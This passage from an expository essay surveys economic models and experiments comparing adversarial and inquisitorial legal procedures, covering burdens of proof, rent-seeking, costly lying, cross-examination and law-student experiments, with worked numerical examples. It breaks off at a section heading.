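A salary may have another advantage when one party is powerful. Parisi reports that the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer suggest France turned to state-employed judges in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries because litigants could otherwise bribe or threaten the people who decided cases. England was more peaceful and could rely on juries. If they are right, the choice between the two procedures originally had more to do with protecting judges and jurors than with finding evidence.

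### Giving the burden to the side with the proof

Dewatripont and Tirole's argument is about how much evidence people will look for. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares the procedures when the amount of information is fixed. An arbitrator can investigate a dispute herself or ask the two parties to make their cases. Shin assumes that the investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, and still finds the adversarial procedure strictly better. Its advantage comes from a well-chosen burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator learn something even when neither party produces conclusive evidence.

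An example much simpler than Shin's model shows how. A manufacturer and a buyer disagree about whether a machine was sound on delivery, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The manufacturer has verifiable proof of the truth with probability 0.9 and the buyer with probability 0.1. An investigator would find proof with probability 0.5, the average of the two.

Suppose the manufacturer has the burden of proof, so it loses unless it proves that the machine was sound.

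- If the machine was sound, the manufacturer proves it 90% of the time and wrongly loses the other 10%.
- If the machine was defective, the manufacturer cannot prove otherwise and rightly loses.

Since each case is equally likely, the arbitrator makes a mistake 5% of the time. The investigator learns the truth half the time and has to guess the other half, so she makes a mistake 25% of the time.

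The arbitrator is using sceptical inference. If neither party proves anything, there is a 90% probability that the machine was defective, because a manufacturer with a sound machine would nearly always have produced proof. An investigator who finds no proof, by contrast, is no closer to knowing whether the machine was defective.

But the choice of who bears the burden of proof is crucial. A buyer who had to prove that the machine was defective would fail in 90% of the cases where it was, and the arbitrator would be wrong 45% of the time, far more often than the investigator. An arbitrator who doesn't know which side is more likely to have proof may therefore do better to investigate.

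In the example, only the better-informed party's knowledge matters. If each party had proof with probability 0.5, the arbitrator would make a mistake 25% of the time, as often as the investigator. Making the manufacturer better informed and the buyer less informed reduces mistakes, even if their average probability of having proof stays the same. Shin (1996), an earlier version of the same article, describes the general pattern as increasing marginal returns to a party's information, meaning that each improvement is worth more than the one before. The arbitrator's own information does not have increasing marginal returns when she investigates. Shin finds a strict advantage for the adversarial procedure, whereas the example sometimes gives a tie.

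Shin's comparison assumes that the investigator is only as well informed as the average party, which is open to question. If she could search the manufacturer's files, she might find proof 90% of the time too. She would then make a mistake 5% of the time and would not need to choose a burden of proof. The comparison is most persuasive where an outsider can't easily get at what the better-informed party knows, because it is in somebody's head or only an insider would know where to look. It also assumes that the parties can't falsify their evidence. The economist Federico Vaccari later found that the ranking can reverse when they can.

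In the patient's lawsuit, this reasoning would often put the burden of proof on the doctor, who holds the notes and knows what he did, but the ordinary rule puts it on the patient. An American court can ease the patient's burden through *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that rarely happens without it.

### Two extremes or one average?

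A piece of evidence is often one estimate among many rather than proof. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats each procedure as a way of turning a sample of such evidence into an estimate. In the adversarial procedure, each party produces the piece of evidence that favours it most, and the court uses the difference between these extremes. In the inquisitorial procedure, the court uses the average of the whole sample. The parties' advantage is that they know more, and the investigator's is neutrality. Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither procedure is always better.

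A standard result in statistics shows that two extremes can give a better estimate than an average of all the evidence. Suppose there are ten readings, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a judge who doesn't know where that range begins or ends is trying to find its midpoint. One party shows her the highest reading and the other shows her the lowest. She takes the point halfway between them, which statisticians call the midrange. Her estimate will, on average, be closer to the true midpoint than that of an investigator who averages all ten readings.

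Both methods are right on average, but they differ in how far a typical estimate strays. With n readings, the variances are

midrange: 1 / [2(n + 1)(n + 2)]

average: 1 / (12n)

With ten readings, the variance is 1/264 for the midrange and 1/120 for the average. The typical error, measured by the standard deviation, is about 0.06 for the midrange and 0.09 for the average. The investigator would need 22 readings to match what the judge learns from two biased parties with ten.

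The extremes do well here because the range has hard edges. The highest and lowest of ten readings are usually close to those edges, so their average is usually close to the midpoint of the range. Once the judge has seen these two readings, the other eight add nothing useful. Two partisans are therefore enough in this example, provided they report the extremes, although the comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaška, whom Parisi quotes, complained that the adversarial judge sees a world "illuminated by two narrow beams of light".

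Long tails reverse the ranking. Suppose ten builders estimate the cost of repairing a roof. The lowest estimate is $9,000, nine of the estimates average $10,000, and one builder says $100,000. The average of all ten is $19,000, which is too high, but the midrange is $54,500. The average dilutes the wild estimate with nine sensible ones, while the partisan procedure picks out only the highest and lowest, which depend mostly on luck when extreme readings can lie far from the rest.

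This can happen even when the tails aren't very long. With ten readings from an ordinary bell curve, which has no limits but makes extreme values rare, the variance of the midrange is almost twice that of the average. A party that can consult many experts and call only the most helpful one is presumably drawing from a distribution without firm limits. A dispute over when a train arrived is closer to the ten readings between 0 and 1 if a signal log fixes the earliest and latest possible times.

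The comparison also assumes that both parties choose from the same ten readings. If the plaintiff could choose the highest of twenty readings, while the defendant could afford only five and chose the lowest, the midrange would average about 0.56. The investigator's average would still be 0.5.

### What does it cost to have two sides search?

The economist Gordon Tullock thought that adversarial litigation wastes money because much of what one side spends only cancels out the other side's spending. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means using up resources to compete for wealth that already exists. In 1988 Tullock and the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner took opposite sides in a debate over adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. According to Parisi's summary, Posner preferred the adversarial procedure because the people who bear the costs and receive the benefits of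 a lawsuit can shape it, while the inquisitorial procedure gives judges more power and enlarges the public sector.

Parisi's model puts a figure on the waste. Two parties are fighting over an amount R, and each party's expected share equals its share of the total spending. If the plaintiff spends P and the defendant spends D, the plaintiff's expected gain is

R × P/(P + D) − P

An extra dollar of spending raises the plaintiff's expected share by R × D/(P + D)² dollars, so the plaintiff keeps spending until this equals one dollar. The defendant does the same. In equilibrium each spends R/4, so together they spend half the value of the dispute.

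If $100,000 is at stake, each side spends $25,000. They would get the same result by spending $10,000 each, but an agreement to do so wouldn't last, because another dollar from either side would then bring in about $2.50. With N rivals, total spending rises to (N − 1)/N of the amount at stake, so four rivals would spend $75,000 between them.

If the judge also investigates, and her own findings carry a weight of I in the decision, between 0 and 1, the parties compete over only the remaining weight. Their total spending falls to (1 − I)R/2. If the judge's findings count for half, the parties to the $100,000 dispute spend $25,000 instead of $50,000. The judge's investigation also costs money.

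An active judge can also save money by saying early which questions matter. American lawyers, who have to prepare everything in advance, collect much material that nobody uses. A court that holds several hearings can tell the parties which questions are still open. For example, if the patient may have sued too late, the court can settle that point before anyone pays a medical expert.

These figures probably overstate the waste. In the contest, a party's share depends on its spending, not on whether it is right. Parisi compares litigation to advertising, in which rivals' efforts mostly offset each other. But in Froeb and Kobayashi's model of a trial, the two sides' spending on evidence can also lead the jury to the truth.

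Parisi accepts that the parties' efforts may improve the decision, and he counts this benefit when he asks what mix of procedures is best. The best procedure is unlikely to be purely adversarial or purely inquisitorial. He finds that the judge's own findings should count for more when courts are efficient at finding facts, when private litigation is expensive or when many parties compete for the same sum. They should probably count for less in prominent cases, where a mistake does more harm and the parties' extra evidence is more valuable.

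Posner has acknowledged that an investigating judge can, in principle, stop gathering evidence when more of it would cost more than it is worth. Private parties have no reason to stop there, and may produce too much evidence or too little. Parisi's calculation assumes that the judge aims at the social optimum, which is optimistic because the judge's own money is not at stake.

### Using the burden of proof to save money

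The burden of proof can reduce these costs by discouraging lawsuits that aren't worth hearing. Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, imagines a $100,000 hearing that establishes with certainty that the defendant owes the plaintiff $1. Society would have been better off without the hearing. The plaintiff probably knew from the start how little was owed, but the court could find out only by holding the hearing.

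In Sanchirico's solution, the court announces that plaintiffs will recover nothing unless their cases turn out to have been worth hearing, so plaintiffs with weak or trivial claims stay away. The value of a hearing depends on how certain it leaves the court and how much money is involved. Suppose a hearing costs the equivalent of $30,000. In one case, the court ends up thinking the proper award is equally likely to be $80,000 or $120,000. In another, it is equally likely to be nothing or $200,000. The average is $100,000 in both.

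Without a hearing, the plaintiff gets nothing, which is wrong by $100,000 on average in both cases. After a hearing in the first case, an award of $100,000 is wrong by only $20,000 on average, so the hearing reduces the expected error by $80,000 and is worth its cost. In the second case, an award of $100,000 is certain to be wrong by $100,000, so the hearing does not reduce the expected error. Under Sanchirico's rule, the court awards $100,000 in the first case and nothing in the second.

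On this account, the burden of proof in civil cases does more than settle exact ties. Sanchirico treats wrongly awarding payment and wrongly refusing it as equally bad, yet his rule favours the defendant in many doubtful cases, because the plaintiff starts an expensive process that other people help to pay for. His rule requires more certainty when a case is expensive to hear and less when more money is at stake, but courts don't seem to vary the burden in this way.

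Once a case is in court, the burden of proof can also save one side the trouble of presenting evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) considers two parties who have access to the same conclusive evidence and know what it shows, while the judge does not. If the patient has the burden of proving that the doctor was careless, she presents the evidence when it shows carelessness and otherwise saves her money. The doctor never presents anything. If the evidence favours him, he wins without it, and if it doesn't, showing it can only hurt him. When the doctor has the burden, their roles are reversed.

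The judge reaches the right decision under either rule, so the choice depends only on cost. Hay and Spier would give the patient the burden if

probability of carelessness × patient's cost < probability of care × doctor's cost

Suppose 20% of doctors in such cases were careless and presenting the evidence would cost either side $10,000. The expected cost is $2,000 if the patient has the burden and $8,000 if the doctor has it, so the patient should have the burden. If the doctor could present the same evidence for $2,000, his expected cost would fall to $1,600 and he should have the burden instead.

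The circumstances of the case can change the probabilities. In Hay and Spier's example, a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient, which a careful surgeon would almost never do. If this raises the probability of carelessness to 90%, and presenting the evidence costs either side $10,000, the expected cost is $9,000 when the patient bears the burden of proof but only $1,000 when the surgeon does.

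Even with discovery, the patient has to do more work than the hospital to find useful evidence. The hospital already knows which of its files matter. The patient can demand the files, but she then has to read them, because she can't take the hospital's word that a particular file contains nothing useful.

Shin, like Hay and Spier, tends to favour giving the burden of proof to a well-informed party, but their reasons differ. Shin wants to avoid mistakes, so he looks for the side more likely to have proof. Hay and Spier take accuracy for granted and look for the side that can present the evidence cheaply or will seldom need to.

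In Parisi's model, another dollar always improves a party's chances, so both sides keep spending. There is no point in spending more in Hay and Spier's model, because the evidence settles the matter. Litigation over a signed contract may fit Hay and Spier's model, while a dispute between medical experts is probably closer to Parisi's.

Where Hay and Spier's assumptions hold, two parties can even be cheaper than one investigator. In the case with a 20% chance of carelessness and equal costs, the patient spends $10,000 on evidence one time in five, or $2,000 on average. An investigator who needed $10,000 to examine the same evidence would spend it every time and reach the same decisions. The saving comes from the four patients in five who say nothing because they know what the evidence would show. If patients had to pay most of the $10,000 to find that out, nearly all of the saving would disappear.

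## What if the parties can lie or bend the evidence?

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a rival can correct a misleading account because whichever side the truth favours can prove it. Often neither side can prove what happened, as when a patient says her doctor never warned her about a side effect, the doctor says he did, and nobody else was in the room. Even when there are documents, a party may be able to alter one, or may accept that it is genuine but dispute what it means.

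### When lying costs nothing

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the simplest case in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows the facts, wants a slightly different decision than the decision-maker does, and can say anything without penalty. Economists call such claims cheap talk.

Suppose an expert knows a patient's loss, which is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $100,000. The judge wants to award exactly that amount, and the expert wants the award to be $10,000 higher. He can't credibly name a figure, because he would add $10,000 if the judge believed him. But he can credibly say whether the loss is above or below $30,000. The judge then awards the average for that range, either $15,000 or $65,000. If the loss is exactly $30,000, the expert wants an award of $40,000, which is halfway between the two. For any smaller loss he prefers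 the lower award, and for any larger loss the higher one, so he has no reason to lie. The more biased he is, the less he can convey. Once he wants the award to be $25,000 too high, the judge can learn nothing from him.

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), added a second informed adviser who speaks after the first. They found that the second adviser doesn't help if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. Even then, one round of advice doesn't reveal the whole truth, although adding a round of rebuttal may.

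Marco Battaglini found in 2002 that even two strongly biased advisers can reveal everything when the decision has more than one part. For example, a town may be deciding how much to spend on roads and on schools. A builder exaggerates the need for roads but has no stake in the schools, and a head teacher does the reverse. The town can ask the builder about the schools and the teacher about the roads.

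When a trial decides only who wins, each party wants to win whatever the truth is. The judge therefore learns nothing from claims the parties can make without effort or penalty, however fiercely they argue. If such a claim improved the chances of a patient suing a doctor, for example, every patient in that position would make it. The same is true of the doctor's claims.

### When bigger lies cost more

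Most lies require effort or carry risk. Forging a medical record takes work, and a wild exaggeration can ruin a reputation. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two parties who both know the truth, want opposite decisions, and lose more the further their reports depart from the truth. A later version, *Competition in Costly Talk*, contains a useful example.

In a simple model, each case has a score, which is positive if the patient should win and negative if the doctor should. Each party reports a score to the judge, who doesn't know the true one. A party gains 1 by winning and loses the distance between its report and the true score, so a lie of 0.4 lowers its payoff by 0.4. When the parties disagree about who should win, the judge follows whichever report is further from zero.

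If the true score is 0.5, the doctor can beat an honest patient only by reporting a score below −0.5. That misstates the score by more than 1, and he would lose more from a lie that large than he would gain by winning. So both he and the patient tell the truth.

If the true score is 0.25, the doctor can beat an honest patient with a report just below −0.25, at a cost of about 0.5. A patient who expects this will exaggerate too. She never needs to go beyond 0.75, because beating a report of 0.75 would cost the doctor more than 1. But if he expects her to report 0.75, he tells the truth. She then has no reason to exaggerate, and once she stops, he wants to lie again.

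In equilibrium, each side tells the truth half the time. The rest of the time, the patient picks a random number between 0.25 and 0.75, and the doctor picks one between −0.75 and −0.25. The doctor wins if he lies and the patient is honest, which happens a quarter of the time, or if both exaggerate and he exaggerates more, which happens an eighth of the time. The judge is therefore wrong 37.5% of the time. The patient is in the right, but she exaggerates as often as the doctor because he could easily beat her if he could count on her honesty.

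More generally, if the true score is a distance s from zero and s is less than 0.5, each side tells the truth with probability 2s, and the judge is wrong with probability (1 − 4s²)/2.

| Distance of the true score from zero | Chance that each side tells the truth | Chance that the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 18% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0% |

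The truth comes out more often in clear cases because the side in the wrong needs a bigger and more expensive lie to win. This is reassuring if mistakes in close cases do little harm, but a patient who wrongly loses her whole claim is harmed just as much in a close case as in a clear one.

### Could a cleverer judge see through the lies?

Vaccari shows that in some equilibria the judge always decides correctly, although somebody still exaggerates. In one of them, the doctor always tells the truth, and a patient who is in the right reports a score of 1, or the true score if it is higher. The judge finds for the patient only if she reports at least 1. A patient in the right is willing to exaggerate that far, but a patient in the wrong would have to lie by more than 1, and winning isn't worth that to her.

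Suppose the true score is 0.3 and the patient says so. The doctor, who always tells the truth, also says 0.3. Both sides agree that the patient should win, yet the judge has to rule against her, or patients would stop paying to lie. That ruling makes sense only if the judge believes that the patient is in the wrong and that the doctor has paid to tell a lie that hurts him. It is much more natural to conclude that the patient has departed from her usual behaviour and that the score is 0.3. But if the judge concludes this, patients can save money by telling the truth, and the equilibrium breaks down.

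Vaccari proves that every equilibrium with perfect decisions has this problem. These equilibria also all break down if there is even a tiny chance that the judge misreads a report. There is an exception, but only when a party can stay silent without even the slightest penalty, because a doctor who never speaks cannot contradict the judge's suspicions.

With a third informed party, nobody gains by lying alone. If two parties report 0.3 and one reports −0.4, the judge can assume that the odd one out is lying. But two parties on the same side can agree to tell the same lie, and Vaccari finds that parties stop telling the truth when they can make such agreements.

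### When an investigator does better

The judge in Vaccari's model still makes mistakes in close cases even though both parties know everything, whereas an investigator's mistakes shrink towards zero as her own information improves. Shin's ranking of the two procedures can therefore reverse once the parties can falsify evidence, as he suspected.

If scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the judge in the example is wrong in one case in six. An investigator who learns the truth with probability q, and otherwise guesses, is wrong with probability (1 − q)/2. She is wrong less often than the judge if q is more than two-thirds. For cases with a score of 0.25, q only needs to be a little more than a quarter.

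This shows only that an investigator can do better. If she seldom finds anything, two parties who sometimes lie are still worth hearing.

The result also depends on the judge having only two options. If the judge sets an amount of money instead, exaggeration can be harmless. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, study an arbiter who hears parties that can misrepresent evidence at a cost. According to *Competition in Costly Talk*, these parties exaggerate in opposite directions and the arbiter can infer the truth. For example, if everyone knows that the patient adds $5,000 and the doctor subtracts $5,000, the arbiter can infer a loss of $40,000 from claims of $45,000 and $35,000. This doesn't work for a yes-or-no decision because each side only wants to reach the threshold for winning, so different cases can produce the same report.

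Exaggeration wastes money even when it misleads nobody. Emons and Fluet find that each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone. But testimony also has a fixed cost, so the arbiter should hear both parties when that cost is low, one when it is moderate and neither when it is high.

### Honest facts and slanted readings

Lawyers can often mislead a court without forging anything. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) studies a trial in which everybody has seen all the evidence and the parties disagree only about what it means. Each side offers a statistical model of how the evidence came about, and each model implies a level of damages. The court tries to choose the model that makes the evidence more likely, and awards the damages that model implies.

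If the court could always tell which model of the evidence was more likely, both sides would offer the most likely one. Whenever the patient exaggerated, the doctor could win with a model that was both more likely and better for the doctor's case, and the patient could do the same whenever the doctor exaggerated. Two partisans would then serve the court as well as a perfect neutral expert.

Real courts are less discerning. Froeb and colleagues cite the statistician Irving Good, who thought that a change from even odds to about 5 to 4 was the smallest change in belief that people can perceive. If the court sometimes picks the less likely model, each side must weigh the larger gain from winning with a more extreme reading against the lower chance of winning with it.

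Let P be how likely the evidence is under the patient's model, and D how likely it is under the doctor's. The patient wins with probability

P^λ / (P^λ + D^λ)

where λ measures how well the court can tell the models apart. When λ is 0, the court is tossing a coin, and both sides make the most extreme claims they can. Suppose the patient's model makes the evidence half as likely as the doctor's does. She wins a third of the time if λ is 1, but only about 6% of the time if λ is 4.

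In Froeb and colleagues' main example, λ is 1 and the evidence consists of two readings, 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the top of the scale stands for $100,000, the best estimate of damages from this evidence is $34,900. In equilibrium, the patient claims $50,700 and the doctor $25,300. The patient wins 43% of the time, and the average award is $36,200, $1,300 above that estimate.

The error favours the patient, whose evidence is weaker. Both readings are in the lower half of the scale, so she has more room to stretch her claim upwards than the doctor has to stretch his downwards, and she loses less credibility by stretching it. She also chooses a model with a wide spread, which makes readings far from the average unsurprising. In effect, she argues that the evidence doesn't prove much. Froeb and colleagues call this an obfuscation strategy and say that anyone with experience of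 litigation or political campaigns will recognise it. The doctor does the opposite and argues that the evidence is informative.

The bias is the smaller problem in this example. The court adopts one side's figure, so its award is either $15,800 too high or $9,600 too low. If the court instead averaged the same claims, weighting each by its side's chance of winning, the award would be off by only $1,300.

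The bias fades as the court gets better at telling the models apart, or as the evidence grows. The average award approaches the best reading faster than the parties' claims do, so two experts can make very different claims even when the court's average decision is nearly right.

Froeb and colleagues compare the partisans with a demanding standard, an inquisitorial court that always finds the best reading. A neutral expert with a favourite theory could easily be wrong by more than $1,300, and nobody would be there to offer a different reading.

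### Does cross-examination help?

Lawyers have traditionally used cross-examination to counter dishonest testimony. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He also warned that a lawyer can use it to "make the truth appear like falsehood".

Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, show why the warning matters. They assume that parties can hide evidence but not fake it, so cross-examination is meant to find out whether a party is hiding something. In their numerical example, every case has one relevant document, which points to the right side 70% of the time. Half of all cases also have a second document, which settles the matter.

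The patient has the burden of proof. If the first document helps her and the second hurts her, she shows only the first. The doctor produces the second if he has found it. If he hasn't, his lawyer can question the patient to suggest that she is concealing something. This questioning will make some honest patients look evasive and will fail to expose some dishonest ones.

The doctor's lawyer wants his questions to make the patient look evasive as often as possible, even if more accurate questions are available, as long as the judge will still rule against a patient who looks evasive. So he pushes until such a patient is exactly as likely to deserve to win as to lose.

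Fluet and Lanzi's figures imply the following for 1,000 patients who show only the first document while the doctor produces nothing:

- Without cross-examination, all 1,000 win. Of these, 420 should have lost, so the judge makes 420 mistakes.
- With cross-examination, 510 look evasive and lose. Half of them, 255, should have won. Another 165 win when they should have lost, so the judge again makes 420 mistakes.

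Cross-examination has only moved some of the mistakes from one side to the other, and it makes decisions worse overall because it discourages both sides from looking for evidence. The patient has less to gain from finding a helpful document because she may lose anyway, and the doctor has less need to find the second document because his lawyer may win without it.

Redirect examination, in which the patient's own lawyer questions her again, repairs much of this damage. A good cross-examiner avoids any question that would let the witness explain her answers, but her own lawyer can ask it. The doctor's lawyer then has to choose questions whose results will still hold after she explains. In the example, the share of patients who fail falls from 44% to about 5% among honest patients and from 85% to about 55% among concealing ones. At these rates, the judge would make about 340 mistakes over the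 same 1,000 patients.

Questioning still leads both sides to look for less evidence, so the overall effect can be positive or negative. Fluet and Lanzi calculate this effect for two sets of possible questions. With the second set, patients look evasive more often, whether or not they are hiding something.

| Procedure | Patient finds the evidence | Doctor finds the evidence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
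| No questioning | 86% | 50% | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only, first set | 79% | 31% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect, first set | 84% | 41% | 77.4% |
| Cross-examination only, second set | 76% | 13% | 71.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect, second set | 83% | 38% | 76.0% |

A judge with direct access to the documents would be right 85% of the time, so even the best of these procedures recovers little of what the parties hide or fail to find.

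These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for real courts. The model is also of little use for studying perjury, because the witness answers every question truthfully and the lawyers only choose what to ask. Some of its lawyers suggest concealment when they know there was none, which would be unethical in practice, but Fluet and Lanzi report that an honest cross-examiner would not change their conclusions about the two kinds of questioning.

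They conclude that a court should either allow no questioning or combine cross-examination with redirect or a substitute for it. In their model, a judge learns as much from cross-examination followed by redirect as from conducting neutral questioning, if the judge could ask the same questions. That supports the German practice of having the court question witnesses first. Under a similar proposal for sexual assault hearings at American colleges, the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones.

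### How much is a check worth?

When two partisans can lie or bend the evidence, how well they serve the judge depends on how much the judge can check and what checking costs. If a check catches a lie one time in ten and the penalty is $100,000, the lie costs $10,000 on average. In Vaccari's example, doubling the cost of lying halves the range of scores in which anyone lies. With scores spread evenly between −1 and 1, the judge's mistakes fall from one case in six to one in twelve. Another doubling reduces them to one in twenty-four, so the first checks prevent the most mistakes.

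Checking one side can also make the other side more honest. According to *Competition in Costly Talk*, when lying becomes harder for one party, both parties reveal more. The opponent has less need to exaggerate to counter the first party's lies.

Penalties for lying don't help with slanted readings of genuine evidence, because nobody has said anything false. The court instead needs more evidence or a better way to compare the readings, which may mean hiring its own experts.

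A check that honest people often fail can be worse than no check, because it penalises them for coming forward. In Fluet and Lanzi's first set of questions, cross-examination alone exposes 85% of the patients who are hiding something, but the judge would still make better decisions without it.

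## What happens when people argue and judge in experiments?

The theories so far assume that people work out what suits them best and then do it. Since the early 1970s, psychologists and economists have put people, often students, into the roles of lawyer, party and judge to see what they do. Experimenters who invent a case know the facts, so they can measure how the lawyers' accounts differ from them.

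### Do two voices keep the judge's mind open?

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, both at the University of North Carolina, began with Fuller's claim that two opposing advocates stop a judge from making up her mind too early. With Allan Lind, they tested it in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972).

The case was a tavern fight. In a very similar version they used a year later, Adams and Zemp, two friends who have been gambling heavily, meet to talk. Zemp knocks Adams to the floor and throws something at him, and Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only question is whether Adams used more force than he needed to defend himself.

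In one experiment, some of the people deciding a case were already biased. Two people presented the facts in the adversarial version, and one person presented them all in the inquisitorial version. The bias affected the decision less in the adversarial version, as Fuller had predicted.

However, the experiment compared two ways of reading out facts that the experimenters had already gathered, so nobody in the inquisitorial version investigated anything. Fuller was worried about an official who settles on a theory and then chooses the next witness to fit it. The experiment supports the part of his argument about listening to evidence.

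In addition, the reduced effect of a prior expectation is good news about accuracy only if the expectation was unjustified. If 80% of defendants in such cases are guilty and the evidence is evenly balanced, then by Bayes' theorem the judge should still think this defendant is 80% likely to be guilty. A procedure that lowered her estimate to 50% would make her less accurate. There are good reasons to ignore such figures in a criminal trial, but they concern fairness to the individual defendant.

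### Do advocates search harder?

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in the tavern case. Each student had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter with points, at a price that rose with every purchase, and then chose which facts to send to the judge. The students believed that any points they saved would increase their pay.

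Half the students were advocates, whose pay also depended partly on winning. The other half worked for the court. Their pay didn't depend on the verdict, and their instructions were to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". The experimenters also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found would favour that student's side. (For students working for the court, who had no side, this meant the share favouring one of the two parties.)

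Averaging over the different kinds of opponent, the students bought this many facts:

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Advocates | Lawyers working for the court |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Advocates searched harder only when the evidence was going against them. Over the whole experiment, the advocates bought an average of 21.7 facts and the lawyers working for the court bought 22.0.

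This result counts against the usual defence of adversarial procedure, which is that partisans find more facts. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a neutral agent may stop searching too soon if her reward depends on the decision. The students working for the court had no such reward and gave up points for every fact they bought, yet they searched as much as the advocates did. Asking them to be fair was apparently enough to make them search, at least in a short experiment.

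The evidence for the extra effort in bad cases comes from 16 advocates and 16 lawyers working for the court. A difference as large as the one between them would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is fairly weak evidence when it is one of three comparisons. The advocates' purchases also fell steadily as their cases improved, which makes the result easier to believe.

### What the judge would have seen

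The advocates sent the judge almost nothing that hurt their side, while the lawyers working for the court passed on nearly the same mix of evidence they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to work out what a judge would have received from both lawyers. The table shows the share of the evidence favouring one party, A.

| Who presents the evidence | If 25% of the facts found favour A | If 50% do | If 75% do |
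|---|---|---|---|
| Two lawyers working for the court | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| An advocate for A and a lawyer working for the court | 33% | 60% | 88% |
| Two advocates | 36% | 50% | 64% |

With two advocates, the distortion always helped the party with the worse evidence. The number of facts the students bought explains most of it. When advocates faced advocates, those with 25% favourable facts bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 6.9 would help them. Those with 75% favourable facts bought only 17, of which about 12.8 would help. If each side showed only its helpful facts, the weaker side would supply 6.9 of the 19.7 facts shown, or 35%, although only 25% of the underlying facts favoured it.

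In the calculation based on Froeb and Kobayashi's model, both sides end up running the same number of tests, so the jury sees the true proportions. The law students instead kept testing when they had bad cases and stopped early when they had good ones.

Lind and colleagues argue that the distortion can be useful because the first facts to turn up may be unrepresentative. Suppose a search produces twenty facts, and only five favour Adams. A judge who knows that most such cases are fairly balanced shouldn't simply accept the 25%. If she gives her experience the same weight as eight facts on each side, her best estimate of the share favouring Adams is (5 + 8)/(20 + 16), or 36%, which happens to match the share the two advocates would have shown her.

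But the advocates cannot tell an unlucky search from a weak case. If only a quarter of the facts really favor Adams, the advocates make his case look better than it is, as Lind and colleagues acknowledge. A judge who already allows for unlucky searches would correct for them a second time, moving from the advocates' 36% to about 42%.

Pairing an advocate with a lawyer working for the court moved the evidence about ten percentage points towards the advocate's side, whatever the starting point. This arrangement resembles German criminal procedure, in which the prosecutor is less partisan than an American one. Lind and colleagues suggest that a country might want it in order to give every defendant the same advantage.

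None of the arrangements gave the judge significantly more information than the others. Each pair supplied about 18 to 20 different facts, and two advocates supplied no more facts than two lawyers working for the court did.

Oddly, advocates who faced another advocate sent the judge slightly more evidence against their own side than those who faced a lawyer working for the court. Lind and colleagues think these advocates had convinced themselves that unfavourable facts were favourable. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them also tended to send more unfavourable facts. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, describes a broader pattern in which playing an adversarial role skews how people interpret the evidence and what they believe about the case. This matters for the models of lying and selective disclosure because most of them assume that a party knows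 how good its case is.

### When only one side knows the damaging fact

The tavern experiments had no correct verdict, so they could not show which procedure gets more cases right. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) reports a series of experiments, run over several years, in which one party, called Mr Right, deserved to win against the other, Mr Wrong. Mr Wrong knew a fact that would discredit him, and the experiments tested whether it would come out.

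In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the evidence and a referee listened in silence before deciding. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

Which procedure worked better depended on what Mr Right knew. The inquisitorial version revealed the truth more often and produced more accurate decisions when only Mr Wrong knew about the damaging fact, but the adversarial version did better on both measures when Mr Right had a clue to what Mr Wrong was hiding.

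The patient's lawsuit shows why this is plausible. If the doctor has rewritten an entry in his notes without the patient's knowledge, her lawyer doesn't know what to ask, and a silent judge won't ask on her behalf. An investigating judge could at least question the doctor about his notes. But if a nurse has told the patient that the notes used to read differently, the patient has a lead and a strong reason to follow it.

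Milgrom and Roberts's theory predicts something similar, since a competitor can correct the maker's selective account only if it has the failing reports. The experiments also suggest that the rival may need only a clue, rather than the whole report, if it is free to pursue that clue. On this view, discovery before an American trial is essential to the adversarial procedure because it gives each side clues to what the other is hiding.

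Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at the cases in which the damaging fact stayed hidden. Shin expected the adversarial procedure to do especially well in these cases, because the arbitrator could count the better-informed party's silence against that party.

The referees did not reason this way. When no information was revealed, inquisitorial referees were more accurate than adversarial ones, the opposite of Shin's ranking. Adversarial referees were also more inclined to divide the money equally.

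When one side deserves all of a $100 stake, an equal split is always wrong by $50, which is no better on average than tossing a coin. A referee who could use silence to pick the right party 90% of the time, and gave that party everything, would be wrong by only $10 on average. Shin's argument about what a judge *can* infer still stands, but a court that relies on it may have to tell the judge to make the inference, for example through a formal burden of proof.

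### Do readers see through silence?

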